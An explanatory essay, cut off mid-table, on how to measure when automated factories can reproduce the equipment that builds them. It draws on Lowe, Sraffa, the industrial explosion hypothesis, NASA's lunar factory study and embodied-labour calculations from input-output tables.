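# Automated production of robots and factory equipment: measuring when the loop closes

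## Automating factories and automating the making of factories

Capital goods, such as robots, machine tools, power plants and factory buildings, are durable products that firms use to make other products. They are themselves made in factories or on building sites. If machines could do all of that work, from the mine to the finished plant, industry could expand without more workers. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect this to happen and physical production to then grow very fast, which they call an industrial explosion. Factories have been automating for two centuries without one, so a rising count of robots is poor evidence that one has begun. It matters more which factories run without people and what they make.

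A fully automated shoe factory would make shoes cheap and plentiful and leave shoemakers looking for other jobs, but it could not produce another shoe factory. The owner would still have to order a building, motors and stitching machines from firms that employ people. A second kind of plant makes robots or machine tools, which Carlsson (1983), in *The Microeconomics of Organization and Productivity Change*, defines as power-driven machines for cutting, forming or shaping metal. Its products can equip a shoe factory, a tractor works or another plant of the same kind, so fully automating it would increase the capacity to build factories.

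Automating a shoe factory frees labour that can be used to build factories, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that 80 of every 100 workers make consumer goods and 20 make capital goods, with fixed hours of work per unit. If every consumer-goods factory were fully automated, up to 80 people could retrain and move to capital goods, where output could rise fivefold, given enough equipment. Output would then stop rising because there would be no more workers to move. Automating the 20 capital-goods jobs removes that limit. The capital-goods plants could keep multiplying, and their products would include the robots to take over the other 80 jobs.

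### Goods that make their own kind

A factory uses up intermediate inputs, such as steel, electricity and leather, in making something else, whereas a capital good wears out over years. The capital-goods sector consists of the industries whose final products are capital goods. It cannot reproduce itself alone, because a lathe needs castings, bearings, wiring and power, and the makers of those need ore, fuel and equipment. The self-reproducing core therefore includes the capital-goods sector and every industry that the sector needs, directly or through suppliers, to build more of itself. Steelworks are part of the core, even though some of their steel ends up in kitchen knives, but shoe factories are not.

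The economist Adolph Lowe drew a similar line in *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation* (1955), which divided production into three groups: "primary equipment" (machines for making machines), "secondary equipment" (machines for making consumer goods), and the consumer goods themselves. Each group runs from the natural resource to the finished product, so the ore and steel that go into a machine tool count as part of primary equipment. That makes Lowe's primary group the nearest precedent for the self-reproducing core. It is narrower than the capital-goods sector, which also includes loom builders. Lowe conceded that coal, steel and even certain machine tools serve more than one group and have to be placed case by case.

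In an economy that only replaces what wears out, primary equipment is a small part of total output. Let *k* be the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, and *d* the share of the stock that wears out each year. If both are the same in every group, Lowe's formulas give the shares of total output as 1 − *kd* for consumer goods, *kd*(1 − *kd*) for secondary equipment, and (*kd*)² for primary equipment. If the capital stock is worth two years' output and a tenth of it wears out each year, *kd* is 0.2 and the shares are 80, 16 and 4 per cent.

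Yet that 4 per cent limits how fast everything else can expand. More looms require more of the machines that make looms, and if those machines are all in use, more of them have to be built first. In Lowe's account, the economy cuts its consumption for a while, so fewer looms and loom-making machines need replacing. The freed capacity goes into making primary equipment, which can make still more primary equipment. More looms come later, then more cloth. People can change jobs (Lowe lets a weaver become a steelworker), but a loom can't be used to make steel. He concluded that the group making primary equipment is the bottleneck that any rapid expansion has to overcome. Carlsson (1983), in *The Machine Tool Industry*, likewise called the trade "tiny but crucial" and reported that about half of the manufacturing industries depended on its machines.

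### What the loop still takes from outside

People were using machine tools to make machine tools well before Lowe's time. British and French engineers invented the prototypes of most modern general-purpose machine tools between 1775 and 1850, according to Trebat's *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America*. American makers then developed special-purpose tools that followed a narrow set of instructions, such as boring gun barrels of one diameter, and required less skill to operate.

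Writers at the time noticed that machines were making other machines. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) quotes Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby*, whose narrator looks over industrial Manchester and finds the sight of "machines making machines" the deepest mystery of all. It also cites a letter that Samuel Butler published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Butler wrote that machinery was already "begetting machinery", often after its own kind, but that it still relied on people to feed it, repair it and produce its offspring, which is broadly true today.

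The loop closed before there was much of a machinery industry. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, dates the growth of specialised machinery makers in the United States to the years after about 1840, when better transport cut the cost of shipping heavy equipment. Until then, each producer typically made a wide range of machines for customers nearby. British visitors in the 1850s still found American works that made locomotives, mill gearing, engine tools and spinning machinery under one roof, partly because demand for any single product would not always keep a large works busy. Rosenberg quotes Marx's remark that steam engines existed before there were labourers whose only occupation was to make them. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, finds a distinct American machine-tool industry, meaning a group of firms whose main product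 was machine tools, only towards 1900.

*Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) summarizes Rosenberg's account of how these makers learned as collective learning, in which a competitive industry that supplies many others builds up a pool of knowledge that its customers draw on. For instance, turret lathes that makers had developed for bicycle wheel hubs were later used to cut crankpins for locomotives. Some of the knowledge was in the machines, and some came with workers who moved between industries. Albert Eames had worked in firearms before he became foreman of a sewing-machine company's foundry, where he introduced the molding press around 1873.

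For the world as a whole, the material loop is already closed. Material closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a system makes inside a stated boundary, measured by mass, part count or value. A company may make few of its own parts, and a small country may import most of its machinery, but the world has no outside supplier. Every lathe now running came from a plant full of other machines, which came from earlier plants. Ores and sunlight come from nature, as they do for living things.

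Industry does not manufacture its workers, however. It needs manual labour to load machines, fit parts, lay cable, pour concrete and make repairs, and mental labour to design parts, program machines, schedule work and notice problems. In Lowe's account of self-reproduction, machine tools make more machine tools only in combination with labour and natural resources. The world's factories have reproduced themselves in the material sense for well over a century, so a claim that some group of factories "reproduces itself" is of little interest if it concerns materials alone.

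### Why workers are the brake

Suppose a factory needs 500 workers in a town where everyone already has a job. If the owner builds an identical factory next door and nobody leaves another job to work there, the two factories share the same 500 workers and each stands half idle. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make this point about the whole economy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Machines have taken over many manufacturing tasks, but labour has always complemented them, so as machines accumulate, the shortage of workers eventually limits output. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the capital stock has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, while capital earns only about a quarter of all income. Most modern income growth must therefore have come from something other than capital accumulation.

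The same shortage of workers explains why rich countries reinvest so little of what they produce. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, observes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. He attributes this to the shortage rather than to impatience, because extra factories would have no staff, and neither would the businesses using the machines those factories made.

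American data from after the war give little support to the idea that automation reaches capital goods as quickly as it reaches everything else. Duke and Brand (1981), in a US Bureau of Labor Statistics publication, found that output per hour in machine tools rose by 1.1 per cent a year between 1958 and 1980, against 2.8 per cent in manufacturing as a whole. Over the 22 years, this compounds to about 27 per cent against about 84 per cent. The gap also reflects factors other than automation. Machine-tool firms kept highly skilled workers on the payroll through slumps, and demand for capital goods slackened after the mid-1960s, both of which lower output per hour even when technique stays the same. Duke and Brand also report that computers and other electronic aids were slow to spread through the industry. The figures cover one trade in one country and leave out its suppliers, but they are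 enough to show that productivity in manufacturing as a whole cannot substitute for a measurement of the labour that goes into capital goods.

### The industrial explosion hypothesis

The hypothesis is that AI and robots will remove the labour constraint by turning labour into something factories can make. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note that Davidson and Hadshar label as rough, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, which then do the same. They expect this loop to start later than the rapid self-improvement of AI software because, they argue, mental tasks are less varied in the fields that matter most, provide far more data to learn from and avoid the frictions of the physical world. In their scheme, AI first directs human workers, then fully autonomous robot factories take over, and eventually machines that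 build on an atomic scale replace those factories. They also expect early robots to specialise in making more robots, because that would be their most valuable use.

MacAskill and Moorhouse define an industrial explosion as a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of industrial expansion. Their self-growing industrial base extracts materials, makes parts, assembles robots, builds whole factories and power plants, and produces the chips used to train the AI that controls it. That list is close to the self-reproducing core. They mean growth in physical things rather than in gross domestic product, which can mislead when some goods become very cheap. If the larger population of AI systems also makes production more efficient, each doubling of the base more than doubles its output, so growth would speed up.

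Binder reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about technology. He supposes an AI that can do the mental work people do, but no further inventions. The robots and chips that replace workers are "simply more capital goods", and the economy can produce them like any others. Standard growth theory holds that countries at the technological frontier need new ideas in order to grow. Binder thinks this holds only as long as workers cannot be manufactured. From official tables of what American industries buy from each other, he calculates that such an economy could double its output about once a year. His version also distinguishes most sharply between automation in general and the automation of capital goods. In his account, how fast the machine economy can expand depends on construction, machining and assembly, and not on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

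The argument depends on automation extending from mental to manual work. Binder emphasizes control, because he thinks the hardware has been good enough for decades. Industrial arms have long exceeded human arms in force and precision, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons and undersea builders have used similar devices, which suggests to him that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. The examples support this but are weaker evidence about cost because, as Binder notes, remote control made economic sense only where a person could not be physically present. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat both control and cost as the main remaining barriers, and compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely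 drunk person. They expect better AI to solve the control problem and mass production to lower the cost.

These works all describe reproduction by a whole array of equipment spread over many factories, not by a single robot that builds a copy of itself. Forethought's note states that individual robots probably will not be able to do that. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and much of the equipment would look nothing like a person. Butler had reached the same idea by 1872. Taylor and Dorin recount that in his novel *Erewhon* he compared a complicated machine to a city or a society, and argued that reproduction by a group is still reproduction, citing bees that pollinate flowers and ant colonies in which only some members breed. A robot arm that bolts together another robot arm is therefore weak evidence that the loop has closed, because people still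 made the motors, bearings and chips, serviced the line and put up the building.

### Dating the onset

If the explosion comes, dating the onset of robot-driven industrial growth will require a stated rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse would say that the explosion is under way once robots are integrated "deeply enough to begin self-sustaining growth". This is the right kind of criterion, but it gives an observer no number to look for, and they also expect the approach to be fairly gradual, because people will have to help build the first capable robots.

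One proposal bases the rule on how much human labour is still needed. The embodied labour of a product is the number of human hours needed to make one unit, including hours worked by all the suppliers and hours spent replacing worn-out equipment. For new capital goods, the residual labour share is embodied labour per unit divided by its level in a stated base year, and the self-reproducing fraction is one minus that share. If a machine tool embodied 1,000 hours in the base year and embodies 50 now, the residual labour share is 5 per cent and the self-reproducing fraction is 95 per cent. The proposal dates the onset from when this fraction, taken over capital goods as a whole, approaches 100 per cent, on the reasoning that labour will by then hardly limit the pace of production.

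In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot", robots do most of the work of making new robots, and people fill only the most senior posts. Measured in hours of work, the self-reproducing fraction would be close to one. But the robots cannot make more robots without the formula for their living material, which is kept in a safe. The part that robots cannot supply, even if tiny in hours, could stop them from reproducing, or a small human workforce could supply it easily while output multiplies. Should the onset be dated from when the self-reproducing fraction nears one, and can anyone measure that fraction well enough to know when this happens?

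## Deciding which industries the self-reproducing system includes

Measuring the self-reproducing fraction requires first deciding which industries the system includes. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 hours of human work to make, from mining to testing the finished machine. Its final assembly line may run with almost no workers. But the firm that owns the line also employs people to machine castings and wind motors, its domestic suppliers employ more, and foreign suppliers employ the rest. The figures below are invented, but any real robot would show the same pattern.

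| Boundary | What comes in from outside | Parts made inside, by value | Human hours inside, per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final assembly line | Every part, the power, the building | 0% | 5 |
| Robot firm | Chips, bearings, steel, power, machine tools | 40% | 150 |
| Country | Some chips, ores and machine tools | 75% | 600 |
| World | Ores and sunlight | 100% | 1,000 |

A wider boundary raises material closure, because goods that were imported are now produced inside the system. It also raises the count of human hours, because the hours of the people who make those goods are now included. Quoting the 5 hours of labour from the first row together with the 100 per cent closure from the last would be misleading, because each figure is correct but no single system has both.

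Robot makers, like lathe makers, are not a closed system on their own. Besides steel and bearings, they buy chips from plants that need very pure water and lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Every supplier also needs power, buildings and transport. One robot maker can double its output without bearing makers having to expand much, because its orders are a small part of their sales. But if every robot maker doubles its output each year, the bearing makers, steelworks and mines have to double theirs too. Any of them that still depends on scarce workers will limit how fast the rest can grow. A test for robot-driven growth therefore needs to cover the whole world, or at least a bloc of countries that imports few capital goods and few materials for making them.

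### A rule for membership

Even when the boundary includes the whole world, some industries are irrelevant to reproduction. The rule is that the self-reproducing core includes the makers of capital goods and all their direct and indirect suppliers. To apply it, an analyst lists those makers, adds every industry that sells them something they use, then adds every industry that sells to those, and stops when a round adds nothing new. Tyre making is included because robots need bearings, bearings need steel, steel needs ore, and ore needs haul trucks, which need tyres. Shoemaking and hairdressing are excluded because the search never reaches them.

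The search has to cover the equipment each industry wears out as well as the materials it uses up. Official input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other, generally count a bearing maker's new lathe as investment rather than a current purchase. Someone who followed only current purchases would miss that bearing makers need lathes.

The economist Piero Sraffa drew nearly the same line in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960). He called a commodity basic if it is used, directly or indirectly, to produce every commodity, and non-basic otherwise. Steel is basic because even a shoe needs a stitching machine, and a stitching machine needs steel. In his system, a cheaper way of making a basic commodity can change every price, whereas a cheaper way of making a non-basic one doesn't change the price of any basic. Similarly, halving the labour needed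 to make steel reduces the total labour needed for lathes, stitching machines and shoes, while halving the labour in a haircut has no effect on the labour needed for a lathe.

A commodity can reproduce itself without being basic. Sraffa's example was racehorses, which breeders need to produce more racehorses but nobody needs to produce anything else. Toy robots that assembled more toy robots could likewise multiply for years without adding to the capacity to build steelworks.

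The core is slightly wider than Sraffa's basics. For example, it includes the makers of shoe-stitching machines, even though lathes and power plants can be built without stitching machines. An analyst calculating the fastest possible growth rate can leave such machines out, since nothing in the loop depends on them. A measurement of the labour in new capital goods should include them, because the hypothesis concerns industry in general and not only the machines that make machines.

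Applied strictly to real data, the rule includes almost every industry. Steelmakers pay for hotel rooms, legal advice and advertising, so nearly every industry contributes to making machine tools, if only indirectly and in small amounts. A better method is to count only the share of each industry's output that ends up in capital goods. If 3 per cent of hotel nights go to people travelling for machine builders and their suppliers, then 3 per cent of hotel work belongs to the core.

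### Workers' boots, chips, repairs and software

Goods that serve only human workers are the hardest to classify. If a steelworker is an input to steel, then so are the worker's meals and haircuts, and practically the whole economy becomes basic. Sraffa faced this choice and treated wages as a share of the surplus, which moved the necessities of life out of the basics. He admitted that this was a drawback, but it is an advantage for judging automation. The measure is meant to show how much human work is left, so it should count the steelworker's hours and leave out what the steelworker consumes. For now, it should also count things the employer buys only because people are present, such as safety boots and canteen equipment, because they are real costs of making steel. When the last workers leave the plant, these purchases stop, and some jobs at the suppliers leave the core with them.

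The system includes chip plants, even though they also supply phones and games consoles, because robots, machine controls and the data centres that run them all need chips. Proportional counting works less well for chip plants than for hotels. A plant that makes a few thousand chips a month needs most of the same kinds of machine as one that makes millions, so a small independent system would need more than a small fraction of a chip plant. This matters a great deal for a factory on the Moon, but hardly at all for the world as a whole.

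Spare gearboxes and the people who fit them belong to the core, because a robot with a worn gearbox makes nothing. A tally of robots built would miss this work because repair produces no new machines. Leaving it out would make a factory look closer to reproducing itself than it is, and the error would be larger for a factory with ageing equipment than for a new one.

Software weighs nothing, so measures of closure by mass omit it, but writing it takes labour. Software used to design or run capital goods belongs in the core. Copying it costs almost nothing, so the labour it adds to each robot depends on the number of copies and on how often somebody has to rewrite it. A control program that took 100,000 hours to write adds 1,000 hours to each robot if the maker sells 100 robots, and six minutes if it sells a million.

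### Von Neumann's sea of parts

The engineering study of closure grew out of a mathematical problem, which *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) traces to John von Neumann. He wanted to establish what logical organisation a self-reproducing machine would need. His first model, the kinematic machine, moves about in a "sea" of spare parts with a tape of instructions. It picks up parts and throws them back until it finds the one specified on the tape, then looks for the next and joins the two. Once the body of the new machine is finished, the parent copies its tape onto the offspring's blank tape and switches the offspring on.

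Von Neumann's machine uses its tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy. This avoids an infinite regress, because a machine that copies itself would otherwise seem to need a complete description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann still thought the model too informal to convince a determined sceptic. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stan Ulam, he switched to a grid of cells, each in one of 29 possible states and affected only by its four neighbours, and proved that self-reproduction is possible there. The proof rules out a paradox but doesn't address the engineering, because the model leaves out the mining and refining of materials.

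The kinematic model makes self-reproduction much easier by drawing the boundary so that the machine is supplied with fairly advanced parts. Von Neumann pointed out that a designer can make the problem disappear by choosing parts that are complex enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. It has literally made a copy of itself, but whoever built the second robot did nearly all of the work. At the other extreme, accounting for every atom is equally useless because the detail becomes unmanageable.

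The engineers on the study, a summer project that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran in 1980, turned this into a programme of four phases. They set it out in the section *Feasibility*:

- Phase A: a robot arm assembles a duplicate from supplied parts and subassemblies, copies its program into the duplicate and turns it on. The duplicate then has to build another, which the team called the fertility test.
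- Phase B: the arm also assembles useful products.
- Phase C: the arm receives only ingots, bars and sheets, so the system has to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
- Phase D: the system receives only ores, minerals and soil.

A robot that bolts together another robot has reached Phase A at most. Its movements might look much the same in Phase D, but the list of things it gets from outside would be different. The team expected each of the last two phases to be much harder than what came before.

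### The lunar factory

The same team sketched a factory that would start at Phase D. A rocket would land a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. The seed would unpack itself and then produce 100 tonnes of its own components a year from lunar soil and sunlight. Both figures were starting assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes because it was very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions and because several subsystems would not work well at smaller sizes. One year was a trial value for the copying time. The team then estimated the seed's components one by one to see whether they fitted.

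| Part of the seed | Estimated mass, tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.14–20 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Electronics fabrication | 3 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2 |
| Navigation transponders | 1 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.08–1.15 |
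| Total as the team gave it | 63.1–145.6 |

The range for the total includes 100 tonnes, which the team took as tentative evidence of feasibility. The lower figures add up to 63.1 tonnes only if the 3 tonnes of electronics equipment are left out. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), lists the same equipment at 7 tonnes, more than twice as much. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in chemical processing, but it concerns the hardest thing in the factory to make.

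To judge whether the seed could feed itself, the team worked out how much soil it would have to process. For each chemical element, let *O* be its share of the finished machinery by mass, *I* its share of the soil, and *E* the fraction that the plant manages to extract. The soil needed per kilogram of machinery, which the team called the extraction ratio, is

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*).

If the plant can extract all its elements from the same soil, the element that requires the most soil determines how much the plant must dig. Suppose half of a machine's mass is iron and 1 per cent is copper. The study gives lunar soil as 13.2 per cent iron and 14.4 parts per million copper, and assumes that the plant extracts 93 per cent of each. Each kilogram of machine then requires about 4 kilograms of soil for its iron and about 750 for its copper. If none of the other elements requires more soil than iron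 does, 4 kilograms are enough for 99 per cent closure by mass, and including the copper requires more than 180 times as much soil.

The team found the same pattern in its own data. For full closure, a factory using the 84 elements that American industry consumed would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, while one using only the 18 elements in the team's own design would need 45 kilograms. But in every case, closure passed 90 per cent at between 2 and 14 kilograms. In the appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the team estimated that a seed handling all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, so it redesigned the machinery around elements that are abundant on the Moon. The 18 elements don't include copper, so the wire is aluminium, which could be insulated with threads of spun basalt.

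The engineers compiled that list using a search much like the one that decides which industries belong to the core. They started with the elements needed for structures, building materials, electronics and magnets, added the chemicals needed to extract them, then added whatever was needed to make those chemicals, and continued until they found nothing more to add. Hydrofluoric acid, for instance, separates silica from the metals in lunar minerals, but it also attacks ordinary pipes and vessels, so the factory needs containers that can withstand it. Which industries belong to the core therefore depends on the designs in use. On Earth, copper mining belongs because people wire machines with copper, and a change of design could remove it.

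A factory that can produce all the elements it needs must still turn them into parts. If the average part weighed 0.1 kilograms, as the team assumed, the seed would consist of about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds. A single casting robot would have to make a mould about every 30 seconds to cover them all in a year. Proving parts closure would mean listing every part and showing that the factory could make enough of each in time. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours of analysis even for the simplest system, and did not attempt it. It argued that the seed would use the same sorts of parts as ordinary machines, such as bolts, shafts, springs and hoses, and that four basic processes (plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make most of them. The list of typical parts does not include ball bearings or chips.

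The team also borrowed a general argument from two NASA engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro. Existing machines consist of a finite number of parts, and making those parts takes a finite number of operations, so a finite set of machines can make them all. The conclusion is true but weak, because that set could be as large as the world economy. *Feasibility* states that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

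Because the cost of closure rises steeply over the last few per cent, the team thought that a lunar factory might do better to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest. Engineers call such imports "vitamins", because the system needs them in small amounts but cannot make them. The usual candidates are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies had found 90 to 96 per cent closure attainable for space factories that would make other products rather than copies of themselves. A reference design published by the National Space Society has 143,000 tons of input from the Moon and 4,900 tons, about 3 per cent of the total, from Earth. Of the input from Earth, 3,500 tons are parts for klystrons, vacuum tubes that amplify microwaves.

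### Mass, part count and value

Closure by mass suits the Moon, where every imported kilogram must travel by rocket, but on Earth it can badly mislead. Suppose the maker of a 100-kilogram robot produces everything except the electronics, which weigh 4 kilograms. Closure by mass is then 96 per cent. But if the electronics account for $14,000 of the $40,000 cost of parts and materials, closure by value is only 65 per cent.

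The percentage of parts that a maker produces itself depends heavily on how the parts are counted. Suppose a robot has 990 mechanical pieces, which the maker produces, and 10 circuit boards, which it does not. The maker then produces 99 per cent of the parts. If each board is counted as 500 components instead of one part, the maker produces 990 parts out of 5,990, or 17 per cent, although the factory is the same. Counting kinds of part instead of pieces would give another figure, since a thousand identical screws are one kind.

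None of these figures measures how hard it would be to close the gap. Making the missing 4 kilograms requires a chip plant, with its lithography machines, pure gases and clean rooms, which is harder to build than everything the robot maker already owns. Closure by value comes closest, because the price of a chip has to cover the cost of the plant that made it. But prices also change for other reasons. If a glut halved the price of electronics, closure by value in the example would rise from 65 to 79 per cent, even though the maker couldn't make anything new.

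RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, is a small system of this kind that people have built. It prints many of the plastic brackets and fittings for another RepRap, and in 2008 the project had a working printer whose plastic parts came from an earlier one. The owner buys the motors, circuit boards and metal rods, and assembles the machine by hand. In the NASA programme's terms, RepRap does a little of Phase C, since it turns plastic feedstock into parts, but it fails Phase A because it can't assemble anything. Its closure by part count depends heavily on whether the count includes nuts and bolts. Hobbyists could easily multiply the printers because manufacturers were already making far more motors and electronics than the hobbyists needed.

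### Imports that double with the system

A system that grows quickly soon exhausts that slack. At 90 per cent closure by mass, every 10 tonnes built needs 1 tonne from outside. Suppose a 100-tonne system doubles every year. It adds 100 tonnes in the first year and imports 10 of them. In the tenth year it adds 51,200 tonnes and imports 5,120. Imports have to grow as fast as the system does, and higher closure only lowers the level they start from. Raising closure from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the tenth year's imports to 512 tonnes, but they pass 5,000 tonnes again within four more doublings.

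If the supply of vitamins from outside is fixed, growth stops being exponential. With 10 tonnes of vitamins a year and 90 per cent closure, the system can build at most 100 tonnes a year, however large it becomes. Replacements also use vitamins, so if a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the system stops growing at 1,000 tonnes, when all 100 tonnes go to replacing worn machines. To keep growth exponential, the makers of vitamins have to expand as fast as the rest of the system, so the membership rule puts them in the core however little their products weigh. How much chip plants would slow the whole system is a separate calculation.

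A project with a fixed goal can bring all its vitamins at the start. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) simulates a single rocket that carries four robots, a base station and several thousand circuit-board modules to an asteroid. The robots make frames, legs and covers for more robots from asteroid material and fit them with the boards from Earth. Over 12 years, the four robots grow to 3,000, with more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment, most of which use simple mechanical programs and have no processors. Jensen describes closure as near 100 per cent, which is fair by mass, but the robot population stops growing when the boards run out.

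In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) argue that almost full closure is vastly easier than full closure, because making chips requires heavy equipment that would be expensive to launch and would tie up much of a young industry. But without full closure, imports eventually become unaffordable. They therefore propose landing equipment that cannot copy itself and having it build cruder machines out of poor materials. Each generation would make a wider range of things than the last, until lunar industry could do without Earth. They compare this to starting with the machines of the 1700s and working forward with help from people who already know how.

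The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The itemised list includes about 390 kilograms of electronics, or 5 per cent of the total mass. If a later generation made everything except its electronics, it would have about 95 per cent closure by mass but would still depend on Earth for every machine that needs a controller.

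| Generation | Mass of a machine relative to the first generation | Share of electronics made on the Moon | What Earth supplies or the Moon adds | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | Earth sends complete machines | People operate the robots, mostly from Earth |
| 2 | 2.5 | none | Earth sends boxes of electronics | Remote |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | crude components only | The Moon adds plastics, rubbers and simple components | Remote |
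| 3 | 1.5 | 90% | The Moon makes circuit cards, Earth sends chips | Remote, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | The Moon builds lithography machines | Closely supervised autonomy |
| 5 | 1 | 99% | The Moon makes chips | Loosely supervised autonomy |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | The Moon makes everything | Nearly full autonomy |

Metzger and colleagues modeled this in a spreadsheet, with about two years per generation. At the full manufacturing rate, Earth launches 41 tonnes in all, and the sixth generation has around 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. At half the rate, Earth launches only 12 tonnes, and the industry reaches 156 tonnes and 60 robots. The slower version requires less mass from Earth because the industry stays near 100 tonnes while each new tonne still needs something from Earth, and begins to multiply only when it can make its own chips on the Moon.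 In the runs where chips are never made on the Moon, the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially.

The researchers entered the steps from 90 to 100 per cent into the model as targets, so the model cannot show that anyone could meet them. If the industry misses a target, the researchers suggest slowing its growth to keep the imports affordable. They did not estimate the cost of the technology that the plan requires, and they call the assessment very rough. The result also depends on how well the robots work. If assembly takes three times as long, the launched mass roughly doubles to 83 tonnes, because the early generations need more robots from Earth. The reason for the order of events is more reliable, because it depends on the arithmetic of imports and not on the details of lunar chemistry.

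Human control is also an import. *Feasibility* distinguishes between closure of matter, energy and information, and counts a lunar factory that people steer from Earth as only partly closed even if it makes all its own parts. Metzger and colleagues expect remote control to need a growing and expensive workforce on Earth, which is one reason they want the robots to become autonomous. If each robot needed one operator at a time, 100,000 robots working around the clock would need several hundred thousand people in shifts, and the next doubling would need as many again. Measures of imported mass or parts don't include these people, so the factory could reach 100 per cent material closure and still be unable to grow without hiring more operators.

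## Measuring the human labour that remains in new capital goods

Embodied labour is all the human work that goes into a product, including the work of remote operators. Economists calculate it for all products at once, mostly from tables that statistical offices already publish, because circular supply chains make it hard to trace one product at a time. For example, a lathe needs castings, the foundry that makes them needs a furnace, and the furnace maker needs lathes.

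### From purchases to hours

Dividing each purchase in an input-output table by the buyer's output gives the amount of each input used per unit of product. Economists arrange these amounts in a square table, or matrix, called *A*, with one column for each product. If a tonne of castings takes 1.1 tonnes of iron, the column for castings has 1.1 in the row for iron.

*A* covers only what production uses up within the year, so it leaves out equipment. A second matrix, *D*, covers the equipment that wears out each year. A bearing plant with 20 lathes, each lasting ten years, has to replace two a year. If it makes a million bearings a year, its column in *D* has two lathes per million bearings.

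The remaining ingredient is *l*, a row of numbers giving the hours that people work inside each industry per unit of its output. Let *v* be the row of embodied hours that the analyst wants to find. The embodied labour of a product is the work done in the plant that makes it, plus the embodied labour of the inputs that the plant uses up and of the equipment that it wears out:

*v* = *l* + *vA* + *vD*.

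The unknown *v* is on both sides because lathes help to make lathes. But there are as many equations as products, so the analyst can solve them together:

*v* = *l*(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1 in matrix arithmetic, and the exponent −1 marks an inverse, the matrix counterpart of division. The inverse adds up the work of successive rounds of suppliers:

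*v* = *l* + *l*(*A* + *D*) + *l*(*A* + *D*)² + *l*(*A* + *D*)³ + …

The term *l* is the work in the plant that finishes the product. The next term is the work at its suppliers, including the makers of its replacement equipment, and the one after that is the work at the suppliers' suppliers. The terms eventually shrink towards zero if the economy makes more of its products than it uses up making them.

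*Measuring total labour productivity in the open economy* (Brondino, Fora Alcalde and Casaú Guirao, 2024) uses the same formula without *D* and traces it to Luigi Pasinetti, who put one of Sraffa's ideas into matrix form. In this tradition labour is the only input that industry does not produce, so in a closed economy a product's embodied labour falls only when someone in its supply chain has found a way to save work. The result reflects current methods, so a furnace from 1990 counts as the hours it would take to build a replacement today, however long the original took.

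### A three-industry economy

An invented economy with three industries is small enough to solve by hand.

| To make one unit of | Machines worn out | Materials used up | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Consumer goods | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The column of worn-out machines supplies the entries of *D*, the column of materials those of *A*, and the last column is *l*. If *m* and *s* are the embodied hours of a machine and of a unit of materials, then

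*m* = 0.3 + 0.1*m* + 0.4*s*

*s* = 0.2 + 0.1*m* + 0.2*s*.

The solution is *m* = 0.471 and *s* = 0.309, and consumer goods then embody 0.640 hours. Adding up the rounds of labour for a machine gradually approaches the same figure. The machine builders work 0.3 hours and their suppliers 0.11, and the next two rounds add 0.039 and 0.014, which brings the total to 0.463. Leaving out wear would give 0.400 hours for the machine, which is 15 per cent too low.

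If machine builders automate 80 per cent of their own work, their direct labour per machine falls from 0.3 hours to 0.06. The embodied labour of a machine falls by only 60 per cent, to 0.188 hours, because some of that labour is in materials production. To deliver one new machine and replace the wear on the machines used in production, the economy has to build 1.176 machines and produce 0.588 units of materials. Before the automation, this took 0.353 hours of labour in machine building and 0.118 hours in materials production. Machine building therefore accounted for three-quarters of the total, and cutting that part by 80 per cent cuts the total by 60 per cent.

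| Direct labour automated | Hours per machine | Hours per unit of materials | Hours per unit of consumer goods | Residual labour share of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.471 | 0.309 | 0.640 | 100% |
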